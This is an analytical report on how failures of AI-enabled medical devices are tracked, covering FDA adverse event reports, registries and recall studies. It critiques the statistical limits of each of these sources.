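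Few registries are as good as the Australian one. Holtzman and Redberg discuss a review that checked the public documents of 46 European registries for heart and joint implants against 33 items of good practice. The median orthopaedic registry reported 60% of the items and the median cardiovascular registry 33%, with the worst results on data completeness and on safety and performance. A registry may do more than it publishes, so these percentages measure openness as well as quality. But outsiders can't judge a registry's failure rates without knowing how complete its data are. The United States has been slow to build an alternative. The FDA's device centre set up a national system for active surveillance of devices in 2016, but the system began monitoring its first two products only in December 2024 and had published no results by November 2025.

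### Conditions to test on AI systems

The hip and artery-closure registries produced believable numbers because they had features that an outsider can check, and each feature has a counterpart for AI. Exposure should be easier to record for AI systems than for implants, but failures should be harder to record. A hospital AI registry or a developer's log could therefore have perfect exposure data and still miss most failures.

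| Condition | How the implant registries met it | Test for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The records cover nearly all use | 99% of Australian joint replacements and about 90% of American PCI procedures | Compare the records with an independent count of use. How much is missing, and does it resemble the rest? |
| Each record identifies the product | Implant details on every form | Can an analyst retrieve every use of one version of the model? |
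| Failures enter the records even if nobody blames the product | Revisions, and complications that needed treatment | Recheck a random sample of uses that looked successful. How many failures turn up? |
| Follow-up is long enough, with known losses | Years of observation and matching with the death index for hips, but only until discharge for the Mynx | How long after use can harm appear, and do the records extend that far? |
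| The benchmark comes from similar use | Implants of the same class, or patients with matching propensity scores | Did the human or rival system face cases of the same difficulty? |
| The alert rule predates the data | Twice the class median, or quarterly tests with a correction for repeated looks | Is there a dated document with the case definition, the threshold and the schedule of looks? |
| The result does not depend on one site | A comparison of busy and less busy surgeons for the ASR; Perclose failed this test | Does the difference remain after leaving out each hospital, city or customer in turn? |
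| The manufacturer cannot block the result | A surgeons' association published the ASR figures over DePuy's objections | Can someone outside the company obtain the counts and publish them without its consent? |

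## Reports on AI medical devices in the FDA's adverse event database

Most AI medical devices have no registry that records each use, so the main public source on their failures in the United States is MAUDE, the FDA's adverse event database. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year and keeps those about AI devices with all the others. Reports about AI devices can't give a failure rate on their own because there is no count of uses to compare them with. They may still support a warning, a trend or a comparison, depending on who files them and what they leave out.

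### How a report reaches the database

A report often begins as a complaint to the manufacturer. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* defines a complaint as any written, electronic or spoken claim that a device on sale is deficient, for instance in its reliability, safety or performance. The manufacturer must assess each complaint and report it if the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

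| Who must report | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Deadline after learning of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

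A doctor's office does not count as a facility, and doctors and patients may report but don't have to. These rules leave a gap in reporting on software that reads scans. A hospital has no duty to report that the software missed a tumour if a radiologist notices in time. If nobody notices, the duty begins only when someone learns that the patient was seriously harmed and suspects that the software contributed.

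FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* limits the death category to cases in which the reporter believes the device was, or may have been, a factor, so not every report that mentions a death is classified as a death report. The classification is the reporter's opinion, and the reporter usually has not examined the device.

The number of records also differs from the number of events. If a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the FDA's files will contain four records of it. One record can also cover many events, because since 2018 eligible manufacturers have been able to send quarterly summaries of malfunctions. Under an older summary programme, more than a million reports went into a database that only the FDA could see, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. The agency ended that programme in 2019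 and released the reports.

*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* which found that the FDA had continued to allow summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. Of the summary reports, 57% described an event "without identified device or use problem", and 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which by itself hid nearly 12,000 events.

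Many reports arrive late. An earlier *BMJ* study covered about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to MedTech Dive, manufacturers sent 71% on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than six months, while 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says over 1.2 million missed the deadline, but the percentages reach that total only if every report without a valid date counts as late. About 600,000 had valid dates showing they were late. Late reports make the most recent months of any trend look better than they were. They also distort comparisons between companies, because three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

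### The replacement of MAUDE in 2026

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace seven databases for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. The agency planned to move device reports into it by the end of May, but the move seems to have taken longer. *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-July, still drew on MAUDE's monthly update. The FDA's download page, which by then held 1.4 million records for the year, also described the transfer as still to come.

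AEMS should be easier to search than MAUDE. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that MAUDE's search page covers only the last ten years and returns at most 500 records at a time. AEMS offers reports back to 1986 and draws charts automatically. But *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, confirms that the reporting duties have not changed, so AEMS will contain the same reports, with no count of how often devices are used. In May the FDA also announced that electronic reports could no longer use certain event codes, so some counts by code may rise or fall sharply in 2026 for clerical reasons.

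### 943 reports on AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of AI in MAUDE. It matched the FDA's list of AI devices with reports from 2010 to 2023, producing a dataset of 823 devices and 943 reports. Nearly all the devices had reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is similar to one already on sale. Reporters classed 857 of the reports (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and 2 as deaths. For devices without AI, malfunctions made up 77% of reports.

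Two products account for 63% of the reports. A bioMérieux laboratory instrument that identifies microbes grown from patients' samples has 319 reports, mostly about wrong identifications. The Dario blood glucose meter, which people use at home with a phone app, has 275.

In Babic and colleagues' table, the four product codes with the most reports cover 776 of the 943 AI reports, or 82%. A product code is the FDA's label for a type of device, so four devices cannot account for more reports than the four largest codes. The table is therefore inconsistent with the paper's statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the AI reports, compared with about 85% for other devices. The reports are still concentrated enough that an average over all AI devices would mostly describe a microbe identifier and a glucose meter.

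The totals also don't show that these two products are bad, because nobody knows how many tests they performed. Babic and colleagues suggest that their makers may be more diligent about reporting. The WAVE platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, but in both the system had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people, which could kill someone if it happened again. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse event. A device without reports may be reliable, but it may also be little used, or its users may not notice its errors.

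Many reports also lack basic facts about the event.

| Information | Missing from AI device reports | Missing from device reports overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The 73% may be too high. Babic and colleagues count 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information", which is 65% of 943.)

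Every report lacks a location, probably more because of the form than because of AI. In the FDA's data files, location belongs to a section that stays blank unless a distributor reported before the manufacturer did. The other gaps may partly reflect one consumer product's large share of the sample. Dario's customers are patients at home, and its reports mention a user who refused to troubleshoot and others who never answered follow-up messages. Because of these gaps, an analyst can't tell whether a program fails more often in small clinics than in the university hospitals where its developers tested it, and such differences often affect AI performance.

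Both death reports concerned the Dario meter. In November 2018 a woman told the company that her husband, who used the meter, had died, and she later clarified that the device had nothing to do with his death. In February 2019 a man reported the death of his wife, also a user, but she had many health problems and nothing suggested that the meter was involved. Under the FDA's rule, neither report belonged in the death category. Counting the reports in that category would have linked two deaths to AI devices over fourteen years, although the narratives don't support linking either one.

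Babic and colleagues also regard a third case as over-reporting, though less convincingly. In January 2019 a hospital patient had a HeartFlow analysis, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. The result was negative, but the patient later developed severe chest pain, and a further scan led to an urgent procedure. HeartFlow traced the false result to a human analyst's mistake and reported an injury. The paper calls this over-reporting because the software had worked, but the reporting rule also covers user error, and the patient received a wrong result from the service either way. Whether the case counts as an AI failure depends on whether the case definition covers only the algorithm or the whole process around it.

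### Failures that exist only in aggregate

Babic and colleagues see a problem with case reports themselves, which better forms would not solve. Suppose a program estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The program has not necessarily malfunctioned, because when an 80% estimate is correct, one in five such patients is healthy.

Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. If the estimates were right, the expected number of ill patients would be 80, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4, so 30 is more than twelve standard deviations too low. The program is clearly badly calibrated, meaning that the share of patients who are ill does not match the risk it assigns them. Yet none of the 70 estimates for healthy patients is a reportable malfunction, because an 80%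 chance of illness leaves a 20% chance that the patient is healthy.

Less obvious errors take more patients to detect. If 70% of the patients given an 80% risk are ill, a clinic with 20 such patients would see about 14 ill instead of 16. That difference is about one standard deviation, so nobody would suspect the program. With 1,000 such patients, the gap would be 100 people, or about eight standard deviations.

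A program can be well calibrated overall but wrong for every patient. Suppose it estimates an 80% risk of illness for each of 100 patients, and 48 of the 50 men and 32 of the 50 women are ill. The total is the expected 80, but the true risk is 96% for the men and 64% for the women. To notice the error, an analyst would need the results by sex and confirmation of who was ill.

The extra complications with the Mynx artery-closure device were also too few for any one hospital to notice, but each complication was a visible event, such as a bleed, that a doctor could have reported. A wrong risk estimate may produce no event that anyone could report. This is a stronger reason to doubt case reports than underreporting, because the failure would be missing from the database even if every reportable event were reported.

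The argument applies only to tools that give a probability rather than an answer, whether or not they use AI. When an AI device that identifies microbes names the wrong species, a laboratory can confirm the error in a single sample. A paper risk chart, however, can be as badly calibrated as a neural network. A manufacturer that discovered poor calibration in its own data might well have to report it, since the legal definition of a malfunction includes failing to perform as intended. But it would first have to compare its predictions with what happened to patients, and case reports start from events that someone has already noticed.

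Babic and colleagues describe further problems that can't be detected from a single case. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when developers train a program on obese younger men and clinics use it on thinner older ones. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease changes, so the same measurements imply a different risk. A program that lacks algorithmic stability gives very different answers for patients who are medically alike. For example, a skin-cancer program that reacts to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin might raise more false alarms for pale patients.

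Even when users notice that a tool is failing, they may not report it. If a program that sorts emergency patients gives poor advice, the doctors may stop looking at it. They have no reason to call that a malfunction, and the manufacturer may never hear about the problem.

### Identifying the AI's contribution

Even when a report exists, it can be hard to tell whether AI was involved in the event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, examined 429 reports on AI devices. AI was potentially involved in 108 of them (25.2%), and another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The share of reports in which AI may have played a part could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%, depending on how many of the unclear cases are counted.

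Another team reviewed 266 safety events from six years of MAUDE reports. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* reports that 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed and 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithms. Patients were harmed in 16% of cases, and human factors, such as how people used the device, played a proportionally larger part in those events.

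*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation syndicated by Tuoi Tre News, counts at least 1,401 reports on listed AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. A report that describes only a wrong result may not be among the 115, even if the software caused the error.

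The estimates of 8%, 11% and 25% are compatible because each uses a different case definition and a different sample of reports. The standard codes for device problems don't single out AI errors either. The September 2026 update of the device problem tally from openFDA, the agency's public data service, lists 11,850 reports under "Computer Software Problem" and 156,996 under incorrect or imprecise results. A wrong answer from an AI program could reasonably go under either heading, and the second also covers errors from an ordinary glucose meter with a bad test strip.

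Ceross and Bergmann (2021), in *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, found that only 215 of the 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019 were about products whose codes marked them as stand-alone software. They also found that the number of software reports grew faster than the number of software products. They suggested that software might be reaching the market too early or that people had become better at reporting it, but warned against reading much into so few reports.

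### TruDi: a rise in reports after an AI feature

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021, after selling it for about three years. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

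Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one report of an injury. After it, Reuters counted at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

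If the first period lasted three years and the second four, reports rose about ninefold, from 2.7 to 25 a year. Chance does not explain this increase, since the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 5 to about 20. The injury counts alone are much weaker evidence. With one injury in three years and ten in four, the interval runs from just above 1 to more than 300, and a ratio of 1 would mean no change.

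A ninefold rise in reports means a ninefold rise in failures per operation only if surgeons used the system equally often in both periods and reported the same share of its failures. Neither is likely. Hospitals adopt a new system gradually, so surgeons usually perform the fewest operations with it in its first years, and lawsuits and news stories encourage people to report. The table shows how failures per operation would have changed under different assumptions, ignoring reports of events that the system did not cause.

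| Operations per year | Reporting fraction | Implied change in failures per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 9.4 times as many |
| Three times as many | Unchanged | 3.1 times as many |
| Three times as many | Doubled | 1.6 times as many |
| Six times as many | Doubled | About a fifth fewer |

The FDA's adverse event database gained an average of 1.6 million device records a year from 2019 to 2021 and 2.7 million a year from 2022 to 2025, which gives a rough measure of how much reporting grew in general. Reports on TruDi grew much faster. The general growth would still account for some of their rise, and the rest could come from more operations, more reporting of this particular device or worse performance.

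Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It added that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI with any injury. The two stroke patients are suing in Texas, and one suit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the AI was added. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

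Integra is right that a report does not establish a cause, but there is also too little data to rule out the AI as one. The most useful missing figures are the numbers of operations with and without the AI software, preferably at the same hospitals in the same months, and the software version involved in each report. A manufacturer is better placed than anyone else to collect them. Without them, the reports are a fairly serious warning signal, because several describe the same specific failure in a device whose purpose is to prevent it.

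Companies and reporters can disagree widely about individual cases, as they did over Medtronic's implantable heart monitors, which use AI to filter out false alarms. At least 16 reports claimed that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems or user confusion. If Medtronic is right, a simple count of the reports overstates the misses sixteenfold, but only the company has examined the cases in full.

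### When MAUDE agreed with a registry

Some evidence suggests that MAUDE can be more reliable than its reputation. In *Comparison of adverse event and device problem rates for transcatheter aortic valve*, Galper, Beery and colleagues (2018) used language-processing software to sort MAUDE reports from December 2011 to December 2014 by type of event, then compared the resulting rates with those in a national registry. The registry covered two heart procedures that doctors perform through a thin tube: TAVR, which replaces the aortic valve, and MitraClip, which repairs the mitral valve with a clip.

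The two sources agreed closely, with an R² of 0.86 for TAVR and 0.77 for MitraClip. Bleeding was the only event whose rate differed significantly. Both sources also showed more patients needing a permanent pacemaker in 2014, after the FDA had approved the CoreValve valve. This is encouraging because the registry independently confirmed a change over time.

The denominator must have come from outside MAUDE, but the paper's abstract does not give the source. The registry is an obvious candidate, since it enrols the procedures. If so, the method could speed up the release of results but could not replace the registry. Three of the four authors worked for Pharm3r, a company that analyses such data, and had an interest in showing that the data are useful. The result may still be right, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence than another paper from the same company.

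R² measures how well a straight line predicts one set of figures from the other, not whether the two sets are equal. If the registry showed rates of 10%, 6% and 2% for three complications and MAUDE showed 1%, 0.6% and 0.2%, R² would be a perfect 1 even though every MAUDE rate was ten times too low. A high R² means that the common complications in one source are also common in the other. That helps to rank complications, but not to estimate how often each one occurs.

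The significance tests do address the frequency, but "not significantly different" means only that the data could not rule out equality. Suppose the registry records 20 strokes in 500 procedures and MAUDE leads to an estimate of 10 in 500. The rates are 4% and 2%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 percentage points. This includes zero, so the difference is not significant, even though MAUDE has missed half the strokes. To show that two rates are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they choose the largest difference they would tolerate in advance, say half a percentage point, and then check that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

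Even if the rates really were close, heart valves would be a favourable case, because a new valve goes in during a hospital procedure, often with the manufacturer's staff present, and a stroke or a new pacemaker is hard to overlook. None of this is true of a program that reads scans. Agreement between MAUDE and a registry may also be weaker evidence today, because the FDA allows some manufacturers to draw their reports from registries, health records or insurance claims, so both rates may come from the same data.

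Reporters had filed 17.5% of the deaths in reports on one heart device, and 24.7% on another, as injuries or malfunctions, although one would expect deaths to be the easiest events to classify. An analyst who searched only the death category would have to multiply the counts by 1.21 and 1.33, respectively, to recover the totals. This error is in the opposite direction from the one in the two Dario reports, so no single correction works for every device. Some of these deaths may have been filed correctly, since the FDA's rule excludes deaths in which the reporter sees no role for the device. A reliable count requires someone to read the narratives.

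### Proposed repairs

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers of AI devices send the FDA quarterly updates on each device's performance and any significant changes to its training data or the conditions in which customers use it. The updates would also cover performance in different groups of patients and tests of whether similar patients get similar answers. They would improve monitoring of calibration and drift. For example, comparing predicted risks with diagnoses each quarter would reveal a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk when only 30 are ill. A dated record of changes would also let analysts match reports with versions of a device, which nobody can do for TruDi from the public data.

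The updates would depend on manufacturers knowing how their devices perform, which they often don't. Checking a prediction requires knowing what happened to the patient, and that is recorded by the hospital, or may be recorded a year later by a different one. Babic and colleagues concede that the mix of patients can change without the manufacturer's knowledge. A company would also be measuring its own product on a sample it chose, unless the FDA set the method or audited the results.

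The paper identifies the missing denominator as an obstacle, but its proposed updates do not include the number of times customers used the device. For software, this would often be the easiest figure to supply. Case reports alone could not give a failure rate, however many there were. But if a manufacturer stated that version 4 of its program had read 200,000 scans in a quarter, and that radiologists had rechecked a random 1,000 of them and found 30 errors, the estimated failure rate would be 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 4%. That interval corresponds to roughly 4,000 to 8,500 errors in the quarter.

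Other proposals deal with individual reports. Stricter quality control would fill in missing dates and catch reports like those on the two Dario deaths. Babic and colleagues would also welcome independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This should make the labels more accurate, but it would delay warnings in a system where hundreds of thousands of reports already arrive late. Filing at once and correcting the record after the investigation would be safer, and the FDA's system of follow-up reports already allows it.

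The paper also supports labels for AI devices, modelled on nutrition labels, that describe the patients on whom developers trained and tested the program. A clinic in California could then see that a program had been tested only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, and be wary of relying on it for young Black women. Such labels might prevent some failures and would help explain others, but they would not record how many occur.

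## Recalls of AI medical devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than an adverse event report, which anyone who suspects a problem with a device can file. In a recall, the manufacturer has decided to correct or remove the product, and the FDA has agreed that it violated the law. By late 2024, manufacturers had recalled about one in twenty of the AI devices on the FDA's public list. That share depends heavily on who looks for faults and on what counts as a recall, so it should not be read as a failure rate.

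### Who decides on a recall

Manufacturers initiate almost all device recalls. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) examined all 3,934 device recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers found the problem in 96% of them, and the FDA found it in nearly all the others. The FDA can order a recall, but it has done so only four times since it gained the power in 1990, and not since 1992.

A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within ten working days, and it can start the correction or removal before the agency replies. FDA staff then decide whether the product violated the law. If it didn't, the action is not a recall. They also assign each recall a class after considering any injuries so far, the patients most at risk, and the likelihood and seriousness of further harm.

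| Recall class | Expected harm | Share of recalls, 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | 9% |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | 88% |
| III | Harm is unlikely | 3% |

The figures probably understate class III problems, because manufacturers must keep a record of such corrections but don't have to report them.

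This system relies on manufacturers to look for problems with their devices. In one of GAO's cases, a 2023 inspection found that a company had broken the law by not reporting that its warming blankets had burned patients. The recall began in December 2024, and without the inspection the records might still show no problem with the blankets.

Since 29 September 2025 the FDA has also published early alerts about potentially high-risk corrections and removals of any type of device. An alert can appear before the agency has decided whether the problem warrants a recall, according to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation. Counting alerts as recalls will therefore raise the total from late 2025 onwards, even if devices are no worse.

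### When a software update counts as a recall

Manufacturers often update software, and most updates are not recalls. FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) classifies a change as a recall only if the device was in violation of the law before the change. One of its examples is a blood test sold as 95% sensitive, meaning that it detects 95% of the samples that contain the substance. Restoring the sensitivity to 95% after it has fallen to 90% is a recall, while raising it from 95% to 98% when the test already works as promised is an enhancement. Similarly, a software update that enlarges an infusion pump's display at users' request is an enhancement, but one that repairs a display that was failing to show the drug settings is a recall.

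Suppose an AI program finds 90% of the tumours in a set of scans and an update raises this to 95%. The update is a recall if the manufacturer had promised 95% and an enhancement if it had promised 90%, though the old version missed the same number of tumours either way. A manufacturer that promises less will therefore have fewer recalls. Outsiders often can't check what the promise was. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025) found a published sensitivity for only 183 of the 505 AI devices that had reported a clinical study.

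According to GAO, a recalled device can stay on the market if it is corrected, but Windecker and colleagues list 43 recalled devices separately from 860 "available for clinical use".

### Three counts of recalled AI devices

Three research teams have matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records. The University of Pennsylvania study that found adverse event reports for only 5.2% of AI devices also counted their recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reused Windecker and colleagues' data. A team led from Johns Hopkins University published *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025).

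| | University of Pennsylvania | Ren and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 691 | 903 | 950 |
| Last clearance included | July 2023 | August 2024 | 2024 |
| Recall records searched up to | Early November 2024 | End of August 2024 | Late November 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 40 (5.8%) | 43 (4.8%) | 60 (6.3%) |
| Recalls in total | 113 | Not counted | 182 |

Part of the difference arises because every device in the Pennsylvania study had been on the market for at least 15 months when the team searched for recalls, while some devices in Ren and colleagues' study had only just reached the market.

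The gap between the other two studies is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues included 47 more devices and found 17 more recalled devices. If the extra devices accounted for the whole gap, manufacturers would have recalled 36% of them, about six times the average. At the rate manufacturers recall new devices, three more months of records would add perhaps eight recalled devices at most. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in how the teams matched recall notices to devices.

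The totals of 113 and 182 also depend on the counting rule. Lee and colleagues count each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a fault shared by two listed devices counts twice. The Pennsylvania data contain several such cases, including a lubricating grease that left marks on images from two different scanners. Just five devices account for 61 of the Pennsylvania recalls, and one of them has 27, for problems such as underestimated radiation doses.

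Software problems led to 85 of the 113 recalls (75%), but some of these were bugs that ordinary programs also have, such as images that appeared flipped, scans from the wrong patient, and machines that would not start promptly. Lee and colleagues sorted their 182 recalls by consequence and classed 109 as diagnostic or measurement errors, which could come from an AI model, a conventional calculation or a bad sensor. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Scanners and other machines that contain some AI therefore account for much of the overall share of devices recalled.

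### Are recalls concentrated in the first year?

Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) came within 12 months of the device's clearance, about double the share reported for all devices cleared through the same 510(k) route. This figure exaggerates the early risk, because the FDA had cleared many of the devices recently and only the older ones had been on the market long enough to be recalled in their fifth year.

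The paper's survival curve corrects for this. It shows that 96.6% of devices had not been recalled after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had their first recall in the first year. Among those not yet recalled, the yearly risk was about 1.6% over the next two years and 0.9% over the two after that, so first recalls do become rarer with age. This may be because new products have more undiscovered faults, or because manufacturers watch them more closely. Age is measured from clearance, and a modified device can receive a new clearance, so some of these "new" devices contain parts that had been in use for years.

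Ren and colleagues report a median of 458 days from clearance to recall. This figure has a similar bias because it covers only the 43 recalled devices, and a device cleared in January 2024 could be one of them only if it was recalled within eight months. The median will tend to rise as the listed devices age, even if manufacturers find faults as quickly as before.

### Does missing clinical evidence predict a recall?

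Ren and colleagues set out to test whether devices with little or no clinical evidence are more likely to face a recall. The raw figures suggest that they are. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those that stated there had been none, and 7.2% of those whose documents did not say. But devices in these groups differ in other ways, so the team used a survival model to compare devices that were otherwise alike. The probability of a recall by time t is

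**F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t ÷ λ)^α × e^η)**

Here λ sets the time scale and η is a weighted sum of the device's characteristics, such as its medical specialty, whether it includes hardware, and the problems people had reported. The risk of a recall rises with the device's age if the shape parameter α is above 1, falls if α is below 1, and stays constant if α equals 1. A characteristic with weight β multiplies the risk at any given age by e^β, its hazard ratio.

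The model included more than 30 characteristics but was fitted to only 43 recalls, so it could easily pick up patterns that were due to chance. To limit this, Ren and colleagues used a Bayesian method with a "horseshoe prior", a starting assumption that most characteristics have little effect. This prior pulls weak effects towards a hazard ratio of 1 but changes strong ones very little.

Missing information about clinical studies had a hazard ratio of 1.39 for recall, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, the true value lies in this range with 95% probability. The range runs from a 16% lower risk to a risk three and a half times as high, and includes no effect (a ratio of 1). For the paper's example device with no reported problems, the chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) with a clinical study and 5.4% (1.6%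 to 19.2%) with the information missing, but the two intervals largely overlap.

The paper nevertheless concludes that missing evidence was associated with a higher risk, because it required only an 80% probability that the hazard ratio exceeds 1. This is a lenient threshold when testing so many characteristics. In a conventional analysis, about 40% of characteristics with no effect would meet an 80% threshold in one direction or the other. The horseshoe prior reduces that share by an unknown amount.

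The effect could also be larger than 1.39. In the raw data, devices with missing information were 2.8 times as likely to have had a recall as those with a study (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 5.9). Some of the drop from 2.8 to 1.39 may be a proper correction, for instance if devices with hardware more often lack clinical studies. Some of it comes from the prior, which shrinks weak effects whether or not they are real. The model also adjusts for reported problems. If poor testing leads to problems and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect that the model is meant to estimate.

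Lee and colleagues found a clearer association, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Their model accounted for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware, which had the largest hazard ratio in Ren and colleagues' study (4.45, interval 1.92 to 10.66). The two studies draw on largely the same devices and recalls, so they are not independent. A link between limited evidence and recalls is plausible, but these data don't show how strong it is or whether better studies of the devices would have prevented any recalls.

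Ren and colleagues' results on reported problems are weaker still. Devices that had appeared in European field safety notices, but not in MAUDE, had 4.28 times the risk of an American recall. However, a field safety notice is a manufacturer's announcement of a corrective action, so some of these notices may concern the same fault as the recall, and the paper does not require the notice to have come first. According to the abstract, use-related problems triggered recalls most often, but the data show only that 12 recalled devices had at least one report of such a problem at some point, compared with 11 for software and 10 for wrong output.

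### Why a recall share is not a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, whereas a recall share is the number of recalled products divided by the total number of products. Suppose two companies each sell a program that reads scans. Company A's program makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 scans. The company rechecks a sample each month, finds the fault and issues a recall. Company B's program makes an error in 1 of every 100 scans, but nobody checks it, so it is not recalled. The recall share is 50%, and the recalled program's error rate is one-tenth that of the other.

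The share of products with a recall also doesn't depend on how much each product is used. If A's program reads 900,000 scans and B's reads 100,000, together they make 1,900 errors per million scans. If the volumes are reversed, they make 9,100, but half of the products have had a recall in both cases.

Adding new products to the FDA's list lowers the share that have been recalled, even if no device improves. By December 2025 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, according to HealthDay (2026). If manufacturers had issued no further recalls after Lee and colleagues' search, the 60 recalled devices found in that search would have fallen from 6.3% of the list to 4.4%.

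The number of recalled units doesn't give a failure rate either. The diagnostic and measurement recalls in Lee and colleagues' study covered 935,063 units, but one unit may be a glucose meter used a few times a day or a program that reads every scan in a hospital. Most of the units may never have failed, and a unit recalled twice counts twice.

Company A's position may be fairly common. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too soon. The companies may also sell more units, make more hardware, or have larger complaint departments, each of which would raise the number of recalls even if their devices were no worse.

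*PROACTIVE-AI*, a web dashboard built on Lee and colleagues' data, predicts each device's risk of recall and presents this as an assessment of how AI software performs. A hospital that avoided devices with high scores might be avoiding the manufacturers that check their products most carefully. The dashboard's developers found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the strongest predictor of a recall, and saw this as agreement between two independent methods. But both methods used the same recalls, so any bias in the recall data would affect both.

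### Devices with reported events: worse, or watched more closely?

In the Pennsylvania study, manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reported adverse events (39%) and 26 of the 655 without any (4%). The recall rate was 9.8 times as high in the first group (95% interval about 5.6 to 17), so chance doesn't explain the difference. One explanation is that devices with serious faults hurt people, which leads to both reports and recalls. Another is that people notice more of the faults in a device with many users and an attentive manufacturer, which also leads to both.

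Differences in detection alone could produce these numbers. Suppose all 691 devices are equally faulty, but people watch 72 of them closely. Each watched device has a 50% chance of a report and, independently, a 40% chance of a recall. The other 619 never have a report and have a 2% chance of a recall. We would then expect 36 devices with reports, about 14 of them recalled, and 655 without reports, about 27 of them recalled. This is almost exactly what the study found. But the arithmetic would be the same if the 72 devices were badly flawed instead of closely watched, so we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

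Device age may contribute too, because older devices have had more time to accumulate both reports and recalls. Of the 36 devices with reported events, 31 came from the earlier part of the sample, before 2021. Recalls may also have prompted reports, but the study did not check which came first.

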